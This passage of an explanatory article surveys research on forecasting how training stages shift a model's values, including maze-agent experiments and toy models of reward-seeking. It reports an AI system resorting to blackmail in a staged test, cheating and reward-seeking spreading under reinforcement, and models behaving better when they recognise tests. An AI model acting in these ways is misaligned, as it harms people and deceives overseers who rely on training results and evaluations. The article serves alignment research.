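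Extrapolation can still work while a training stage continues unchanged. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single component of the change in a model's weights accounted for most of its gains in reasoning, and that this component changed steadily enough to be predicted from earlier training. But that result concerns reasoning skill rather than values, and a developer who switches to new data or a new method has no such trend to extrapolate from.

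OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* came close to a twin study by comparing training for beneficial traits with the same amount of ordinary training. The result of such a comparison can depend on what replaces the training being tested. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers often come from another model, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through only this stage of post-training was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. They could drop small sets of prompts from the training data without removing either trait, but when they kept those prompts and had a different teacher answer them, both traits disappeared. Someone who had only tried dropping the prompts might have concluded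 that they were irrelevant.

Changing the training can also reveal how one phase leads to the next. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, which it learned in three phases. By varying how often training began from particular positions, they showed that the positions most important in the first phase helped cause the shift from the second phase to the third. During the final phase, the network's internal structure kept getting simpler while its behaviour hardly changed, so someone tracking only scores would have missed the change.

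A full trial of a frontier model's reinforcement learning would cost about as much as the actual training run. Developers can run shorter trials or use smaller models, but they then need some theory of how the results carry over to the full run.

### Four assumptions

Developmental cognitive interpretability is a research agenda from 2026 that aims to supply such a theory. It describes a system in terms of motivations, beliefs and goals, and models how training changes them. Since several motivations can produce the same behaviour, its proponents want to use a system's training history as further evidence about which one it has. The agenda rests on four assumptions:

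1. A system's behaviour in situations unlike its training has some structure.
2. A few understandable variables, such as how much the system values each kind of outcome, capture that structure.
3. Researchers can predict how these variables change from information about the training alone, without testing the trained system or looking inside it.
4. Researchers can learn these relationships from similar systems, and the relationships will hold for new training sequences and new situations.

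The last two matter most for the persistence claim. If they hold, a developer could predict a model's values before training it. In the second, "motivation" means a variable that predicts behaviour, whether or not any identifiable part of the network corresponds to it.

### Maze agents with two successive goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the approach on agents that move through small mazes. They worked in four steps:

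1. They trained 12 agents, each to reach a different object in randomly generated mazes. The objects combined three colours with four shapes. Reaching the object earned 1 point, and every other move cost 0.1.
2. They made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a second goal, which was one of the eight red or black objects. With the original 12, this gave 108 agents.
3. They placed every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. An extra colour and two extra shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which form 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair 100 times.
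4. For each agent, they gave every object a score V so that, when the agent reached one of the two,

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B))).

The 24 scores can stand for all 276 choices only if the agent is fairly consistent, because no set of scores could describe strongly circular preferences. To check this, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly 90% of the time. Most agents therefore had coherent preferences, although their training had never required them to.

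Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. After the second stage of training, agents still valued the features of their first goal, even when the second goal had none of them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the shared feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than they would have otherwise.

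### A rule for what the next stage will do

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a rule they call latent policy gradients. An object's score is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on goal g raises its score to a fixed target, and the scores of similar objects rise with it. If training runs to completion with no other objects in the maze, the rule amounts to

new V(x) = old V(x) + [k(x, g) / k(g, g)] × [target − old V(g)],

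where k(x, g) measures how similar the network treats objects x and g as being. The last bracket is the amount still to be learned. If earlier training has already given the goal a high score, the new stage changes little.

Here is an invented example. The target is 3, every value starts at 0, and shape counts twice as much as colour, so two-thirds of any increase goes to the shape and one-third to the colour. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a red plus sign:

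| Feature | At the start | After red cross | After red plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Plus | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

When the second stage begins, the red plus already has a score of 1 because it is red. That leaves 2 points to be learned, and the plus shape gets 1.33 of them. The shape would have got 2 if the agent had trained only on the red plus. The cross keeps its full value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Offered a black cross and a black plus, the agent will choose the cross about two times in three, even though it trained on a plus most recently. If the two stages had come in the opposite order, it would prefer the plus.

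Psychologists call this effect blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone added later, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young's rule closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists use to explain blocking.

To test the rule, they added 190 agents, most of whose training mazes also contained an unrewarded object, and fitted one set of 57 numbers to describe all 298. They measured error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so lower is better:

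| Prediction based on | Error on held-out training sequences | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| The last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Scores fitted to each agent's own choices, also assuming that colour and shape values add together, had an error of 0.125. The rule came fairly close to this without any data from the held-out agents. Predictions were much worse when they ignored the first stage, so earlier training affects what later training produces. The order of the stages mattered less. When Brown and Young fitted the rule to all the agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% or 88% of clear cases, depending on how they treated trials in which the agent reached neither object, but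 this did not test the rule on new training sequences.

The second column of results is the closest to a developer's situation, since the rule had to predict the effect of two stages using only the effects of one. Accounting for order also helped most in this column.

### Why some motivations spread

The maze agents learned to value whatever they trained on. Reinforcement learning for language models usually rewards a result, such as a working program, regardless of the motivation that produced it. Geodesic, an AI safety research organisation, uses a simple mathematical model to examine which motivation then becomes dominant.

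Suppose some of a model's attempts come from an aligned motivation and some from a misaligned one, and both earn the same reward r during training. Their shares of all attempts are p_a and p_m, and the average reward is r̄. In Geodesic's model, reinforcement strengthens each motivation in proportion to how often it occurs and how far its reward exceeds the average. The ratio of the two shares therefore changes at the rate

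d/dt ln(p_a / p_m) = (p_a − p_m)(r − r̄).

The motivation that starts out more common accounts for a growing share of successes as long as some attempts fail. If 6% of attempts are aligned successes, 4% are misaligned successes and 90% fail, the aligned motivation will account for 92% of successes by the time failures fall to 1%. If the starting shares were swapped, the misaligned motivation would reach 92% instead, and test scores from the training tasks would be identical. A developer could predict the outcome from the starting shares, but would first need a way to measure them.

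This model also includes a case that should worry anyone relying on a flat record. An honest approach solves 80% of tasks and earns 0.8 on average, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns the honest approach, and its behaviour seems to settle. But cheating still has a small advantage. Once nearly all attempts are either honest or cheating, the share p that cheat grows in proportion to p²(1 − p)², which gives these relative times:

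| Growth in the share of attempts that cheat | Relative training time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 100 |
| 1% to 10% | 10 |
| 10% to 90% | 3 |

The curve is flat for a long time and then very steep, even though the data, rewards and method never change. A value that has been stable so far in a stage may therefore still change before the stage ends. These times assume smooth training. In practice, a model learns from a limited sample of attempts, and a few early successes at cheating could start the rise much sooner.

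When training covers many tasks, the outcome also depends on how well each strategy transfers between them. *Physics of RL*, a toy model from 2026, divides attempts into reward-seeking ones, which involve reasoning about the reward, and ones that rely on a task-specific skill. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful and the task-specific skill does not improve too fast, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to catch up. Adding tasks usually helps reward-seeking if it gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the task-specific skills do.

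The toy model yields a critical diversity, meaning the number of different tasks above which reward-seeking takes over. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs, and the relationship is roughly a power law:

critical number of tasks ≈ C × (initial share)^(−k),

where C and k depend on the other settings. If k were 0.5, for example, reward-seeking that started out 100 times rarer would need ten times as many tasks to dominate.

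Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published on 3 December, offers a more general framework. It breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure these pressures instead of arguing about them. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is plausible because spreading training over more tasks leaves less practice for each task-specific skill. If a developer divides 10,000 attempts evenly among 10 tasks, each task-specific skill gets 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 tasks, each skill gets only 10, while training can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere on all 10,000.

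If the prediction is right, developers face a trade-off, because they vary training partly to make models more capable. But strategies that work across environments need not be bad. As a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic also generalises well and is not reward-seeking. A habit of doing what users ask might spread in the same way if training consistently rewarded it. The toy model also doesn't penalise strategies for being hard to learn or use, and adding such a penalty could change which strategy wins. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that practising a task without thinking about reward never improves a model's performance on that task when it does think about reward.

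The evidence from real training runs is mixed. Reward-seeking grew during o3's capabilities training, as these theories would allow. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same contrastive method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not reproduce the effect. Olmo's training may have lacked the conditions that favour reward-seeking, or the implanted documents may not have worked as well on that model. A good theory would have predicted which of the two models would change.

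### Forecasts that depend on the random seed

*Value Dynamics*, a five-week course project, tested simple forecasts on language models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. It first gave each model a value, such as a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The value was then measured again with different prompts.

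The forecast borrows from the mathematics of animal breeding. Breeders can change a trait only if the animals vary and the breeders' choices are related to it. Similarly,

average of kept answers − average of all answers ≈ spread × agreement,

where spread is the standard deviation of the answers' value scores and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. With a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the average of the kept answers is 0.15 higher than the average of all the answers. The model should then move towards the kept answers. If every answer has the same score, the spread is zero and no judge can change the value, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that GRPO could not rebalance models that always gave the same answer.

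The project's rule used only first-round measurements to predict a run's final value, with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. The rule also shows where a developer might intervene. In one experiment, replacing the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answers reversed a run that had nearly reached the top of the scale.

However, some runs that differed only by random seed moved in opposite directions. The judge's agreement depends on the answers it judges, which change as the model trains. Small differences between runs changed the agreement enough to raise the value in some runs and lower it in others. A forecast that held agreement at its first-round level could not account for this divergence. Adding random noise to the forecast produced a range of outcomes instead, and 89% of the final values fell inside ranges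 meant to contain 80%.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) found an even wider spread. Zhong trained 60 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model on the same prompts in the same order, and let each copy choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Zhong worded the request for a reward one way for half the copies and another way for the rest. Some copies came to claim human-like feelings, one kind of persona expressed loyalty to a political party, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project. Letting a model grade itself also removes the outside standard that normally pulls runs together, so ordinary training runs should diverge less.

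When chance matters this much, the forecast should be a distribution over possible outcomes. The most anyone can say in advance may be that this stage will preserve the model's honesty in about 90% of runs, and a developer who trains only one model will still not know whether it is in the other 10%.

### What remains to be shown in language models

As of December 2026, no one has demonstrated the full method on a language model, which would mean predicting its motivation after an untried training sequence from information about the training alone. Sun and colleagues came close by predicting value changes from a preference dataset, but their prediction covers only a single stage. *Value Dynamics* also falls short of this because it needs measurements from the first round of the run it predicts.

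The maze agents were also much simpler, with 4.8 million parameters each and at most two stages of training. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their data cannot show how often the same sequence would produce different preferences. This matters because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that identically trained maze agents could split between two goals.

Brown and Young also knew which features to include, because they had built every object from a colour and a shape. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. A theory without a variable for reward-seeking could fit a model's past values well and still fail to predict that reward-seeking would appear. Values may also not simply add up. For instance, a model might be honest with users but dishonest with graders, and no single value for honesty would describe that.

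A harder problem is that researchers have to fit any such theory to systems whose values they have already measured. If those systems recognise tests and behave better in them, the theory will predict their test scores rather than their values. Researchers could fit it to models too weak to do this, but applying it to stronger ones would again mean extrapolating beyond the observed range.

A developer can predict the effect of a training stage before running it, and so before a dangerous model exists. The prediction also does not depend on how the model behaves when tested, which matters most for models that can recognise a test. For a small, safe model, it is usually better to run the stage and test the result.

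Researchers could test the approach on small open models by training them on known sequences of character traits, then predicting the results of longer sequences before running them. Each sequence would need several random seeds, and the predictions would have to beat both a forecast of no change and a rule based only on the last training stage. Even before the approach passes such a test, a developer can compare its forecasts with ordinary test scores. If a stage was predicted to weaken a model's honesty but the scores have not changed, the forecast, the scores or both are wrong, and the developer has a reason to find out which before training further.
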